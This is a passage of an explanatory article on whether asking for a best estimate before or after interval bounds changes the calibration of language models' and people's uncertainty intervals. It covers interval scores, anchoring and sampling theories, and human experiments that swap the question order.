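# Does question order change how well language models calibrate their uncertainty intervals?

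## What interval calibration is and how question order enters

Interval calibration is how closely the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the true value matches the share the forecaster expects. A person or language model estimating an unknown number can give a single figure, called the best estimate or point estimate, and an interval, which is a lower and an upper bound with a probability that the true value lies between them. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the true value about nine times in ten is well calibrated. Psychologists have studied whether it matters if people give the point estimate or the interval first, and their results conflict. No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of this order in language models.

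Two users might ask a model to forecast the population of Montreal in 2027. One asks for its best estimate and then for two bounds that should contain the true figure with 90% probability. The other asks for the bounds first. An ideal forecaster would give both users the same three numbers. A real model might give a wider interval in one order than in the other. Its intervals might also contain the true figure more often in one order, which is a separate effect because a wide interval in the wrong place still misses. The best estimate might also change, for instance by moving towards the middle of a range the model has already written.

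*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of numerical forecasting, reproduces a reply by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to a request for a forecast of this number. The model gave a point forecast of about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area and then, unprompted, a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million. At least in this reply, the model put its best estimate first when it could choose the order. It attached no probability to the range, so there is no stated level to check the range against.

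### Coverage, width and overprecision

The nominal level of an interval is the stated probability that it contains the true value, most often 90% in this literature. Statisticians write the remainder as α, so a 90% interval has α = 0.1. Coverage, which psychologists call the hit rate, is the share of intervals in a set of questions that contain the true value. Width is the upper bound minus the lower bound.

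Coverage can only be measured over many questions, since a single interval either contains the true answer or doesn't. It also varies by chance. On 100 unrelated questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals would usually contain the true answer for 84 to 96 of them, so a difference of a few points between two question orders on a short test is not evidence that order affects calibration.

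A forecaster is overprecise when coverage falls below the nominal level because the intervals are too narrow. The term comes from psychology, where Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated it from two other errors that researchers had also called overconfidence. A student overestimates his performance if he thinks he answered five quiz questions correctly when he answered three, and overplaces himself if he wrongly thinks he came top of the class. Overprecision is excessive certainty about the accuracy of one's beliefs, and a forecaster can be overprecise even if every guess is too low. The usual test is to ask people for 90% intervals around quantities such as the length of the Nile. In the studies that Moore and Healy cite, those intervals contained the right answer less than half the time. Language models fall short too, though by less in QuantSightBench,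 where the best of 11 models reached 79.1% coverage.

Moore and Healy also point out that a common way of measuring confidence, asking "how sure are you that your answer is right?", doesn't distinguish overprecision from overestimation. With this question, being too sure of an answer is the same error as overestimating one's score. Intervals make it possible to measure the two separately. Much of the work on language models' confidence uses the "how sure are you" format, so its findings don't necessarily apply to intervals.

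Coverage alone is easy to game. A model that answers every question with "between minus infinity and plus infinity" has perfect coverage but conveys no information. A model can also hit a nominal level of 90% exactly by giving absurdly wide intervals on nine questions and an absurdly narrow, wrong one on the tenth. So if one question order produces higher coverage than the other, it may just have produced wider intervals, and we need a measure that weighs the gain in coverage against the extra width.

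### The interval score

The standard measure is the interval score, also called the Winkler score. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) gives it in its simplest form:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

Here l and u are the lower and upper bounds, and d is the distance from the true value to the interval, or zero if the interval contains the true value. Lower scores are better. The multiplier 2/α is 20 at the 90% level, 40 at 95%, and 200 at 99%, so the penalty for a given miss grows with the forecaster's stated confidence.

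Suppose one order of asking yields the 90% interval [80, 120] and the other yields [60, 150].

| True value | Score of [80, 120] | Score of [60, 150] |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 40 | 90 |
| 130 | 40 + 20 × 10 = 240 | 90 |

If the truth is 110, both intervals contain it and the narrow one scores better because of its smaller width. If the truth is 130, the narrow interval misses by 10 and its score rises to 240. When the truth lies above the narrow interval, the two scores are equal at 122.5, where the penalty for missing by 2.5 matches the wide interval's 50 extra units of width. A single question therefore can't settle which interval was the better answer, so researchers average the score over many questions.

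The factor 2/α determines where a forecaster should place the bounds. Raising the upper bound by one small unit adds one unit of width, and reduces the penalty by 2/α units if the truth lies above the bound. These effects balance on average when the probability of the truth lying above the bound is α/2, which is 5% for a 90% interval. The same argument applies to the lower bound. To get the lowest expected score on a 90% interval, a forecaster should therefore report the values that it believes the truth has a 5% chance of falling below and a 5% chance of exceeding. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting one's actual beliefs gives the best expected score.

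The interval score does not include the best estimate. GPT-5.1's best estimate for Montreal differed from the midpoint of its range, 4.74 million. If changing the order moved the best estimate but not the bounds, the interval score would stay the same, and a researcher would have to measure the error of the best estimate separately.

The raw score also works poorly when the answers to different questions vary greatly in size. An interval 440,000 wide is fairly tight for the population of Montreal but far too wide for the number of countries in OPEC, and the Montreal question would dominate a simple average of the two scores. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore replace each bound and the true value with its logarithm before computing the score. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) use the same log version in their theoretical analysis and prove that the best bounds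 under it are still the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the forecaster's beliefs.

Taking logs turns differences into ratios. The interval [80, 120] has a log width of ln(1.5), about 0.41, and so does the interval from 80 million to 120 million. If the truth is 130, the log score of [80, 120] is about 2.01 against 0.92 for [60, 150], so the ranking is the same as in the table. Rankings can change in other cases because intervals of equal width in plain units can have different log widths. For example, [50, 100] has a log width of about 0.69, while [100, 150] has one of about 0.41. A question order that only shifted both bounds upwards by the same amount would therefore seem to narrow the interval on the log scale. The log version also can't be used for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as a change in temperature.

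### Four formats that look alike

Much of the confusion about order arises because studies describe different question formats in similar words. Under *bounds first*, the respondent gives the lower and upper bounds and then the best estimate. Under *best estimate first*, the order is reversed. Under *range only*, the respondent is asked for the bounds but not for a best estimate. Under *separate bounds*, the lower and upper bounds are requested in two different questions, which may go to the same respondent at different times or to different respondents.

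In several protocols for questioning experts, the bounds come before the best estimate. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes one, the four-step method, in which an expert gives the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value, a best estimate, and finally a probability that the range contains the truth. The rationale is that thinking about extremes brings more evidence to mind, and that an expert who hasn't yet named a best estimate can't anchor on it. The evidence that this order helps people is mixed, so a study of models shouldn't assume that it does. Mandel and colleagues found that order made no difference to the calibration of people's intervals. Of the two earlier experiments they discuss, one found no effect on hit rates and the other found *less* overprecision when the best estimate came first.

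Researchers who study language models often ask for only a range. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) gives the model a list of general-knowledge questions, such as the number of nations in OPEC and the year Bell patented the telephone, and asks for a 90% interval for each. The prompt warns that intervals can be too wide as well as too narrow. Epstein and colleagues ask for rough magnitudes, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Their model returns two whole numbers, L and U, which stand for the range from 10^L to 10^U.

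To isolate the effect of order, both versions of a question have to ask for the same three numbers (a best estimate and the two ends of the range). If one version asks only for the range and the other asks for a best estimate first, any difference in width could come from the extra question instead of the order.

If a respondent gives the lower and upper bounds separately, each with 90% confidence, the two bounds form an 80% interval. The truth has a 10% chance of falling below the lower bound and a 10% chance of falling above the upper bound. Scoring the answers as a 90% interval would show a shortfall in coverage even if the respondent were well calibrated.

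Some prompts fit none of the four. In the QuantSightBench template, the model fills in a lower bound, then a median, then an upper bound. Because the median comes between the bounds, the benchmark's results are useful on coverage but can't be classified under either order.

### How earlier numbers can affect later ones

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word, or one or more digits. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, and that text includes whatever it has already written. In the best-estimate-first order, the lower bound is thus a continuation of the question *and* of the best estimate. With b for the best estimate, the probability of a full answer is

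P(b, l, u) = P(b) × P(l | b) × P(u | b, l)

and in the bounds-first order it is P(l) × P(u | l) × P(b | l, u). If all these terms came from one consistent joint distribution, the two products would be equal and order would make no difference. Nothing guarantees that they do. The two prompts are different texts, and training a model to predict the next token doesn't force its answers to different prompts to agree. Token-by-token generation makes an order effect possible, then, without making it inevitable or saying which way it would go.

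Numbers that a model writes in a single reply depend on each other. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) had models give five estimates of a probability in one reply, each with a weight. For one unlikely statement about a fictional hiker, a GPT-6.1 model wrote 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with values on both sides of the 2% it gave when asked for a single figure in a separate call. Jhang treats such estimates as interdependent, not as independent samples. They are probabilities rather than interval bounds, but a best estimate and two bounds written in one reply depend on each other in the same way.

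There is also evidence that a model encodes much of its answer before it writes any digit, in which case question order would matter less. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B, a small older model, a series of numbers to continue. They trained probes, which are small networks, to predict the next number from the model's internal activations. The probes recovered its order of magnitude with over 90% accuracy and also tracked how widely the model's answers would spread over repeated sampling. The activations therefore held information about both the centre and the uncertainty before the model began writing the number. However, continuing a series is very different from answering a factual question with stated bounds, and the spread that a probe recovers from the activations may differ from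 the spread that the model states.

Reasoning models also complicate the effect of question order, because they generate a reasoning trace, often long, before the visible answer and may settle on numbers there. A prompt that requires bounds first controls the layout of the answer, but the model can still work out a best estimate in the trace and then build the bounds around it. This can happen even without a separate trace. Epstein and colleagues ask only for a range, but they let the model write brief reasoning before its two bounds, so a best estimate could still appear earlier in the reply.

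Studies disagree about how early in its reasoning a model settles on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) cut reasoning traces short after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. On maths, logic and science questions, the model typically settled on its final answer at a single sentence, 13–23% of the way through the trace for one Gemma model and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. The study kept only traces in which reasoning had improved the answer, so these figures leave out questions the model could already answer without reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on Qwen3-4B and found that the forced answer ever changed in only 32% of queries. That average includes tasks where the model chose a software tool, in which the answer hardly ever changed. On multiple-choice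 questions, about half of the answers changed.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a contrary result. A quarter of the way through the trace, a probe identified the final multiple-choice letter 29.4% of the time, barely above the 26.7% achieved by always guessing the most common letter. Its accuracy reached 91.5% only at the end. The probe was weak because it saw a window of just 64 tokens, and the model could have had an answer to give if forced even when the probe failed to read one from its activations. None of these experiments involved intervals.

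Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that once a model has written one line of reasoning, its distribution over answers narrows around that line, which inflates its confidence. This narrowing is fine if the reasoning uncovered something true, but it is overprecision if another run would have reasoned its way to a different number with equal confidence. In that case, the overconfidence that makes the interval too narrow is already present before the model writes the first field of its answer, whichever field that is.

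## What theories of judgment predict about order

Psychologists have several explanations for why people's ranges are too narrow. Few address question order directly, but each implies a prediction about its effect, and these predictions conflict.

### Adjustment from a starting number

The oldest explanation is anchoring and adjustment. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) proposed that people often estimate a quantity by starting from a number, the anchor, and adjusting it. They usually adjust too little. People can produce the anchor themselves. In one demonstration, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated,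 so the order changed their estimates by changing the anchor they produced.

Tversky and Kahneman explained narrow intervals in the same way. Someone looking for a value that the Dow Jones has only a 10% chance of exceeding will naturally start from a best estimate and move up. If she moves too little, her upper bound is too low, and likewise her lower bound is too high. In most of the studies they reviewed, intervals that should have missed the truth 2% of the time missed it about 30% of the time.

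Suppose a person's beliefs justify a best estimate of 100 and an interval from 60 to 160, but she always moves only 70% of the way from her starting point to the value she should reach. If she gives her best estimate first and starts from 100, her lower bound is 100 − 0.7 × 40 = 72 and her upper bound is 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 142. Her interval is 70 wide instead of 100. If she is asked for bounds first and works inwards from values that are clearly too extreme, 0 and 300, her lower bound is 0.7 × 60 = 42 and her upper bound is 300 − 0.7 × 140 = 202. This interval is 160 wide, more than twice as wide as the first, although her beliefs and her tendency to stop early are the same.

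If a forecaster's beliefs are accurate and follow a normal distribution, shrinking her 90% intervals to 70% of their proper width cuts coverage to about 75%. For this narrowing alone to make 98% intervals miss 30% of the time, people would have to set them at only about 45% of their proper width.

Epley and Gilovich (2006) argued in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* that people who adjust from a number of their own adjust too little because they stop once they reach a plausible value. Simmons and colleagues (2010) describe this as a loop in which people test a value, adjust it if it seems wrong, and test again. Many values usually seem plausible, so the loop tends to end at one near the anchor. Someone setting a bound therefore stops at the innermost plausible value when moving outwards from a best estimate, and at the outermost when moving inwards from an extreme.

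*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggests that people also stop adjusting early because they avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. In one of its studies, participants adjusted less after considering whether the outcome would fall within a smaller distance of the anchor. A stated best estimate gives people a point to measure that distance from, so this account also implies narrower intervals when the best estimate comes first.

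However, people asked for bounds first may not start from the extremes. Tversky and Kahneman assumed that people think of a best estimate even when nobody asks for one. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, point out that on a strict reading, anchoring then predicts no difference between people who state a best estimate and people who don't. They quote an imagined respondent who has to give a 98% range for US imports of foreign cars in 1968. The respondent reasons from the size of the population to about 900,000 imports, then adds and subtracts a few hundred thousand. A language model can also form an unrequested estimate in its reasoning trace and adjust from it.

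The first bound can also become an anchor for the second. If the person in the example correctly gives 60 as her lower bound and adjusts upwards from it, she reaches 60 + 0.7 × 100 = 130. Her interval is 70 wide, as narrow as when she started from her best estimate. So the anchoring argument for asking for bounds first depends on people starting each bound from its own extreme.

The adjustment model has also done badly in recent tests. If people adjust in steps, those with less time should end up closer to the anchor. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and didn't find it. In the first study, participants estimated river lengths after seeing hints of about half or twice the true value. Estimates were about 1,570 km longer with the high hints, so anchoring was strong,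 but a two-minute limit didn't make it significantly stronger. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the model but still think adjustment models have the most potential for future research.

This first study is weak evidence against adjustment, because the time limit may not have hurried participants much. Those under the limit spent about half as long on the task, but most answered only 12 to 17 of the 30 questions, so they may have spent about as long on each question as everyone else. They also reported feeling hardly any more time pressure. The experimenters also supplied the anchors in all four studies, whereas respondents produce their own best estimates. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants mentioned adjustment when describing their thinking only if they had generated the anchor themselves.

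### Small samples from memory

Sampling theories explain narrow intervals without assuming an anchor. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) gives the example of a person who doesn't know the population of Burma. She remembers that Burma is in Asia, recalls a few Asian countries whose populations she knows, and uses the 25th and 75th percentiles of those populations as her 50% interval. Her only mistake is to treat this small sample as representative of the whole continent. With four countries in the sample, her 50% interval would cover 39% of the true values even if the sample had the right centre, because small samples understate spread. Small samples are usually off-centre as well, which lowers the figure to 34%.

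The arithmetic is simplest if she uses the whole range of her sample as a "100%" interval. If she recalls n countries at random, the unknown country is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1. It falls outside her range if it is the smallest or the largest, which happens with probability 2/(n + 1). Coverage is therefore (n − 1)/(n + 1), or 50% with three countries. Hansson and colleagues also found, in a simulation with real population figures, that "100%" intervals from three cases contained about half the true values.

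Best estimates seem to come from small samples too. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) compared two models of how people guess a single value. In one, people have already learned the whole distribution. In the other, they draw a sample when the question arrives, and short-term memory limits its size. The second model predicted the data better in all four experiments. Participants sometimes guessed values they knew, when probed, to be the least likely.

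Sampling also offers another explanation for an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman took as support for anchoring. One group gave an upper or lower bound for each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, choosing each bound so that the true value had a 10% chance of lying beyond it. A second group saw the median answers and judged the odds that each exceeded the true value. The two groups should have agreed on odds of 9 to 1, but the second group's median was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the first group had anchored on best estimates and the second on even odds or the value in the question. The model of Hansson and colleagues predicts a gap in the same direction without anchors, because the share of a small sample that falls inside a given range is a nearly unbiased estimate of the true share, but a range built from the same sample is too narrow.

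In this basic model, question order has no effect on the interval's width, because the best estimate and the bounds all summarize the same few cases. Order would matter only if it changed which cases come to mind.

Answering an extra question may bring more cases to mind. According to Mandel and colleagues, the psychologists Soll and Klayman suggested that producing several estimates gives people a wider base of evidence. Soll and Klayman were explaining why separate questions about the two bounds reduce overconfidence, but the idea extends to a best estimate. If thinking about the best estimate brings a fourth country to mind before the person sets her bounds, the coverage of her full range rises from 50% to 60%. On this account, putting the best estimate first widens the interval.

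A stated number could instead determine where sampling starts. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023), Zhu, Sundh and colleagues replace independent recall with a chain in which each value that comes to mind tends to lie near the one before. A person who has sampled five values can use the second lowest and second highest as a 60% interval. The best estimate is the latest value in the chain, and each new chain starts where the previous one ended or at a number mentioned in the question. Someone who has just stated a best estimate would therefore start sampling for the bounds at that estimate.

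When a chain of samples starts at the centre, the early samples are too similar. Suppose each value keeps 80% of the previous value's deviation from the centre, plus enough random noise to give the correct spread in the long run. The first new value then has a standard deviation 60% as large as it should be, and the fifth about 94%. *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026), which provides software for simulating such models, shows this clustering in estimates that follow a comparison with a nearby number. If the clustering also affects intervals, stating the best estimate first should narrow them, and the narrowing should fade as people sample for longer.

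In Zhu and colleagues' sampling model, estimates can also move away from a nearby number after a question such as "were there more than 25 dots?", because people keep sampling until the evidence favours one side and then reuse those samples for their estimate. A request for a best estimate doesn't require choosing a side, so this effect gives little reason to expect wider intervals. But if people kept the values they had sampled for the best estimate and added new ones, their bounds would rest on a larger sample, which would offset some of the narrowing.

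### Round numbers and written guesses

Bruza, Welsh and colleagues (2011) suggested in *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?* that giving a best estimate first can widen an interval, because the estimate takes a round number that could have been a bound. Someone who thinks in multiples of 100 might give a range of 100 to 200. If the experimenter asks for a best guess first, the same person has to choose 100 or 200. The range then becomes 0 to 200 after a guess of 100, or 100 to 300 after a guess of 200, which is twice as wide in both cases. If the experimenter asks for the bounds first, the person can still say 100 to 200, and any difficulty in finding a round number between them affects only the best estimate.

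The size of this effect depends on how coarsely people round. Bruza and colleagues expected it to be smaller in experts, who use more precise numbers, and thought that anchoring might then become visible. It should also be small for a language model that writes precise figures. GPT-5.1 gave its Montreal forecast to the nearest 10,000 with a range 440,000 wide, so moving one bound outward by 10,000 would widen it by about 2%. The effect could be much larger if a prompt allowed only whole powers of ten.

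Rounding can hide the effect of anchoring. The person who adjusted from 100 and reached 72 and 142 would report 50 and 150 if she rounded to the nearest multiple of 50. If she had been asked for the bounds first and had correctly arrived at 60 and 160, she would have reported the same bounds after rounding. An experimenter would find no order effect, even though anchoring had shifted both bounds before rounding.

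Block and Harper proposed that intervals may also widen because writing down a single figure makes people realise how little they know. If so, people should rate their own ability lower after writing the figure. To separate this effect from anchoring, Block and Harper asked some participants to form a best estimate and keep it in mind without recording it. A silent estimate should narrow the range too if the number acts as an anchor, but it shouldn't widen the range if people become cautious only when they write the number down.

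### When order cannot matter for a language model

If a language model draws its best estimate and both bounds from a single joint distribution, the chain rule of probability implies that its intervals will have the same average width, coverage and average interval score regardless of question order. If a model that samples from its own probabilities shows an order effect, the two prompts must have produced different joint distributions.

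This is true however strongly the bounds depend on the best estimate. Suppose a model answers "100, between 90 and 110" half the time and "200, between 180 and 220" the other half. If we ask for the bounds first, the model still gives each interval half the time, even though the best estimate seems to anchor the bounds when it comes first. A correlation between best estimates and bounds is therefore not evidence of an order effect. Showing that the bounds move when we insert a best estimate the model would rarely have chosen is not enough either, because under Q an unusual best estimate may go with unusual bounds.

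The argument does require the model to sample from its own probabilities. Researchers can instead set the temperature, which controls the randomness of each token, to zero, so that the model always writes the most probable next token. Then an order effect can appear even with a fixed Q. Suppose Q contains three possible replies:

| Probability | Best estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | [80, 120] |
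| 35% | 110 | [90, 150] |
| 25% | 120 | [90, 150] |

With the best estimate first, the model picks 100, the most probable value, and continues with [80, 120]. With bounds first, it picks 90 as the lower bound, which has a probability of 60%, and continues with [90, 150]. The second interval is 50% wider, even though the model's probabilities are consistent. To test whether the prompts produce different distributions, researchers need to sample many replies at a temperature of one, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

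The human mechanisms then become hypotheses about how the two distributions might differ. They make these predictions about order:

| Mechanism | Width with best estimate first, compared with bounds first | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting outwards from a stated best estimate, but inwards from extremes when bounds come first | Narrower | Intervals are at least as wide with the best estimate first |
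| Adjusting from a silent best estimate in both orders | No difference | Stating the best estimate first reliably changes the width |
| Avoiding adjustments that feel extreme | Narrower | Bounds lie at least as far from a best estimate stated first as from one stated last |
| Reading all three numbers off one small sample | No difference | Order changes the width although people recall the same cases |
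| Recalling more cases because of an extra question | Wider | People recall no more cases before setting their bounds |
| Sampling in a chain that starts at the stated number | Narrower | The narrowing is just as strong when people sample for longer |
| Using up a round number | Wider | The widening is just as large among people who give precise numbers |
| Realising one's ignorance by writing a guess | Wider | A silent best estimate widens the interval just as much |
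| Drawing from one joint distribution (language models) | No difference | The distribution of intervals differs between orders at a temperature of one |

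## Human experiments that swap the order of bounds and best estimate

Few researchers have tested these predictions by swapping the order. In most of the experiments cited on this question, one group gives a best estimate and then a range, while another group gives only a range. Soll and Klayman (2004) and Mandel and colleagues asked everyone for both bounds and a best estimate, and varied when the best estimate came. Neither team found that the order changed how often the intervals contained the truth.

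### Experiments in which everyone gave all three numbers

Mandel and colleagues ran three online experiments with Canadian and American adults. Each participant answered 18 questions by giving percentages. Six were on general knowledge, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Participants could have looked these up, so the other twelve were about the survey's own respondents. Six of those asked what share of respondents had done something, such as petting a cat in the last three days, and the other six asked what share had answered a factual question correctly.

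One randomly chosen group gave a best estimate, then the lowest and highest plausible values, and then their confidence that the true value lay between them, from 50% to 100%. The other group answered the same questions with the best estimate last. Participants chose their own confidence level after setting the bounds, whereas most tests of language models fix the level in advance.

| Experiment | Order | Width (points) | Confidence | Coverage, rescaled to 80% | Error of best estimate (points) |
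|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (179 people) | Best estimate first | 42.0 | 74.4% | 62.4% | 22.1 |
| 1a | Bounds first | 42.7 | 72.8% | 67.6% | 20.5 |
| 1b (217 people) | Best estimate first | 43.6 | 75.8% | 67.5% | 21.6 |
| 1b | Bounds first | 41.4 | 75.1% | 67.1% | 19.7 |
| 2 (154 people) | Best estimate first | 38.6 | 73.5% | 60.5% | 21.5 |
| 2 | Bounds first | 41.9 | 72.8% | 64.3% | 20.1 |

Order had no significant effect on width, confidence or coverage in any of the three experiments. Intervals were slightly wider when participants gave the bounds first in experiments 1a and 2, but slightly narrower in 1b.

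Pooling the published means and standard deviations gives a rough estimate of how large an effect the three experiments could have missed. Intervals were about 0.1 points narrower on average when people gave the best estimate first, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, or 7% of the average width. An effect as large as the one in the worked example of anchoring above, where starting from the extremes more than doubled the width, is therefore very unlikely for questions like these, but a difference of a few per cent is still possible. Coverage was about 2.5 points higher when people gave the bounds first, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points.

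#### Rescaling intervals to a common level

Because participants chose their own confidence levels, Mandel and colleagues had to convert the intervals to a single level before comparing coverage. They used a formula from the literature on questioning experts:

lower bound = B − (B − L) × (S / C)

upper bound = B + (U − B) × (S / C)

B is the best estimate, L and U are the stated bounds, C is the stated confidence and S is the target level, which is 80% here. If someone gives a best estimate of 40 and is 50% confident in a range of 30 to 60, the distance from the estimate to each bound is multiplied by 1.6, which gives 24 to 72. If they were 100% confident, each distance would shrink by a fifth, which gives 32 to 56.

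Stretching an interval in proportion to confidence is only a convention. If a person's beliefs follow a normal distribution, an 80% interval is 1.9 times as wide as a 50% interval, so the formula stretches too little. A perfectly calibrated person who always gave 50% intervals would reach only about 72% coverage after rescaling. With 74% intervals, close to the average confidence in these experiments, coverage would be about 78%. Overall coverage in the three experiments was 65%, 67% and 62%, so the formula can account for only a small part of the shortfall from 80%.

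The formula also makes the rescaled bounds depend on the best estimate. If changing the order moved the best estimate in the example from 40 to 45 but left the stated bounds unchanged, the rescaled interval would shift down from [24, 72] to [21, 69], even though the best estimate went up. A researcher who rescaled intervals this way could find that order affected coverage when it had changed only the best estimate. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for a fixed level.

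#### Incoherent answers

An answer is incoherent if the best estimate lies outside the person's own bounds or the lower bound exceeds the upper. Mandel and colleagues discarded incoherent and incomplete answers, and excluded participants who had too few usable answers. About a quarter of the answers in experiments 1a and 1b were incoherent. In experiment 2, the researchers added reminders of how the numbers should relate, and the share fell to 11%. The exclusion rule removed 40% of the remaining participants in experiment 1a, 39% in 1b and 22% in experiment 2. The excluded participants scored lower on a test of cognitive ability.

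Excluding people after random assignment can bias a comparison if one order produces more exclusions than the other. The final samples included 291 people who gave the best estimate first and 259 who gave it last. If the two groups started the same size, chance could easily explain the difference in size, so there is no clear sign of bias.

A more basic problem is that question order may itself cause incoherent answers. Someone might set bounds of 20 and 40, then change their mind on a new page and decide that 50 is most likely. The rule discards these cases. Researchers testing a language model should count incoherent answers separately for each order before deciding what to do with them.

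#### Why an effect could have stayed hidden

The instructions listed all four questions at the start, so people in the bounds-first group knew they would have to give a best estimate and may have formed one silently before setting the bounds. In experiment 2 the reminder made this more likely, because it told participants, as they set their bounds, that the lowest value should be below their "BEST response", which the bounds-first group had not yet given.

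The sliders may also have affected the results. Under the anchoring account, people who give bounds first produce wide intervals because they work inwards from both ends of the scale. But every slider started at zero, so both groups had to move the upper bound up from there rather than down from 100. Mandel and colleagues also note that they paid everyone equally regardless of accuracy, and that order might matter more if people had a reason to try harder.

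#### The accuracy of the best estimate

Order did make a small difference to the accuracy of the best estimate. In all three experiments, and for all three types of question in each, the average error was smaller when the best estimate came last. Only one of the nine differences was significant on its own: in experiment 1b, the average error on questions about other respondents' knowledge was 18.6 points with bounds first and 22.4 with the best estimate first. Pooling the experiments gave an effect of d = 0.285, or a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.117 to 0.453. This is an improvement of one and a half to two points on an average error of about 21.

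Mandel and colleagues call this weak evidence and warn that pooling one's own experiments has risks. They also doubt the usual explanation, that setting bounds makes people think of more evidence. If it did, people who set good bounds should also give good best estimates, and the link between the two should be stronger when the bounds come first. Instead, the correlation between the error of the best estimate and the coverage of the interval was weaker with bounds first (−0.34) than with the best estimate first (−0.40), though the difference was not significant.

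#### The earlier test by Soll and Klayman

Later papers describe Soll and Klayman's result differently. According to Mandel and colleagues, participants in Soll and Klayman's third experiment gave a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. They gave it before, between or after the bounds, and the order didn't affect the hit rate. Bruza and colleagues, however, list the same article among five that reported wider ranges when people were asked for a best estimate first.

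Both descriptions could be correct if asking for a median widened people's ranges by the same amount wherever the question appeared. But a median question that came last could widen the bounds only if people knew it was coming or went back to revise their answers. Only Mandel and colleagues' description mentions the median's position, so it is the better guide to the effect of order.

### Adding a best estimate to a range question

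The other experiments with people's own best estimates mostly compare best estimate first with range only, rather than with bounds first, so they can't show how setting bounds affects a later best estimate. They are still informative about the interval, because someone who sets the bounds without knowing that a best estimate will follow is in the same position as someone who gives only a range. The two formats differ when people can read ahead, as Mandel and colleagues' participants could, or revise earlier answers.

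Block and Harper reported the best-known result of this kind. In their second experiment, 76 psychology students gave 50% ranges for 12 quantities each. Some students had familiar quantities, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, and others had unfamiliar ones, such as the area of Singapore. Half of them wrote down a best estimate before each range and the other half gave only the range. Four more experiments, with between 46 and 150 participants, added people who saw someone else's estimate or formed one without writing it down, and the last two asked for 90% ranges. Coverage on the unfamiliar quantities was as follows:

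| Experiment | Nominal level | Range only | Own estimate written first | Own estimate kept in mind | Another person's estimate shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 34.6% | 46.1% | | |
| 3 | 50% | | 41.7% | | 26.8% |
| 4 | 50% | 35.0% | 46.7% | | 32.9% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.5% | 43.8% | 35.0% | |
| 6, without ability rating | 90% | 34.8% | 45.2% | | 30.8% |
| 6, with ability rating | 90% | 34.4% | 39.6% | | 35.2% |

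In every comparison, people who wrote down an estimate first had higher coverage than people who gave only a range, usually by about ten percentage points. Anchoring on a stated best estimate would have lowered coverage instead. Block and Harper got a similar gain in their first experiment by printing a warning against overconfidence, which raised coverage on unfamiliar quantities from 28.7% to 38.3%.

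A ten-point gain in coverage is nearly enough to correct a 50% range with 35% coverage, but not a 90% range. The 90% ranges contained the truth about as often as the 50% ranges did, so even when people wrote an estimate first, coverage was about 45 points too low. On familiar quantities, people who gave only a range were already well calibrated at the 50% level, with coverage of 49.6% in experiment 2 and 47.5% in experiment 4. Writing an estimate first raised coverage to 58.3% and 52.9%. It therefore seems to raise coverage whether or not people's ranges are too narrow, although the two increases on familiar quantities may be due to chance.

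It is less clear that wider ranges caused the improvement. Block and Harper measured width as the ratio of the upper bound to the lower. In experiment 5, the average ratio was 3.9 for people who gave only a range and 5.6 for people who wrote an estimate first, and the difference across experiments 5 and 6 was significant. The difference was not significant in the experiments with 50% ranges, where Block and Harper attributed the higher coverage to ranges that were slightly wider and slightly better placed, though neither effect was significant on its own.

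People who kept a best estimate in mind without writing it down had the same coverage as people who gave only a range, and almost the same width (ratios of 3.7 and 3.9). This fits the view that people form a best estimate even when nobody asks for one. It also means the improvement came from something about writing the estimate down.

Block and Harper proposed that writing down an estimate makes people notice how little they know. To test this, they asked some participants in experiment 6 to rate their ability to estimate each quantity, on a ten-point scale, before giving the range. The average rating was 3.5 after writing an estimate, 4.3 without one, and 5.1 after seeing another person's. These ratings match the proposal's prediction, but the coverage figures fit it less well. If doubt about one's ability is what improves coverage, giving a rating should also have helped people who gave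 only a range. Their coverage was nearly the same with the rating (34.4%) as without it (34.8%), even though ranges were wider overall when people gave a rating.

#### Experiments with less clear or opposite results

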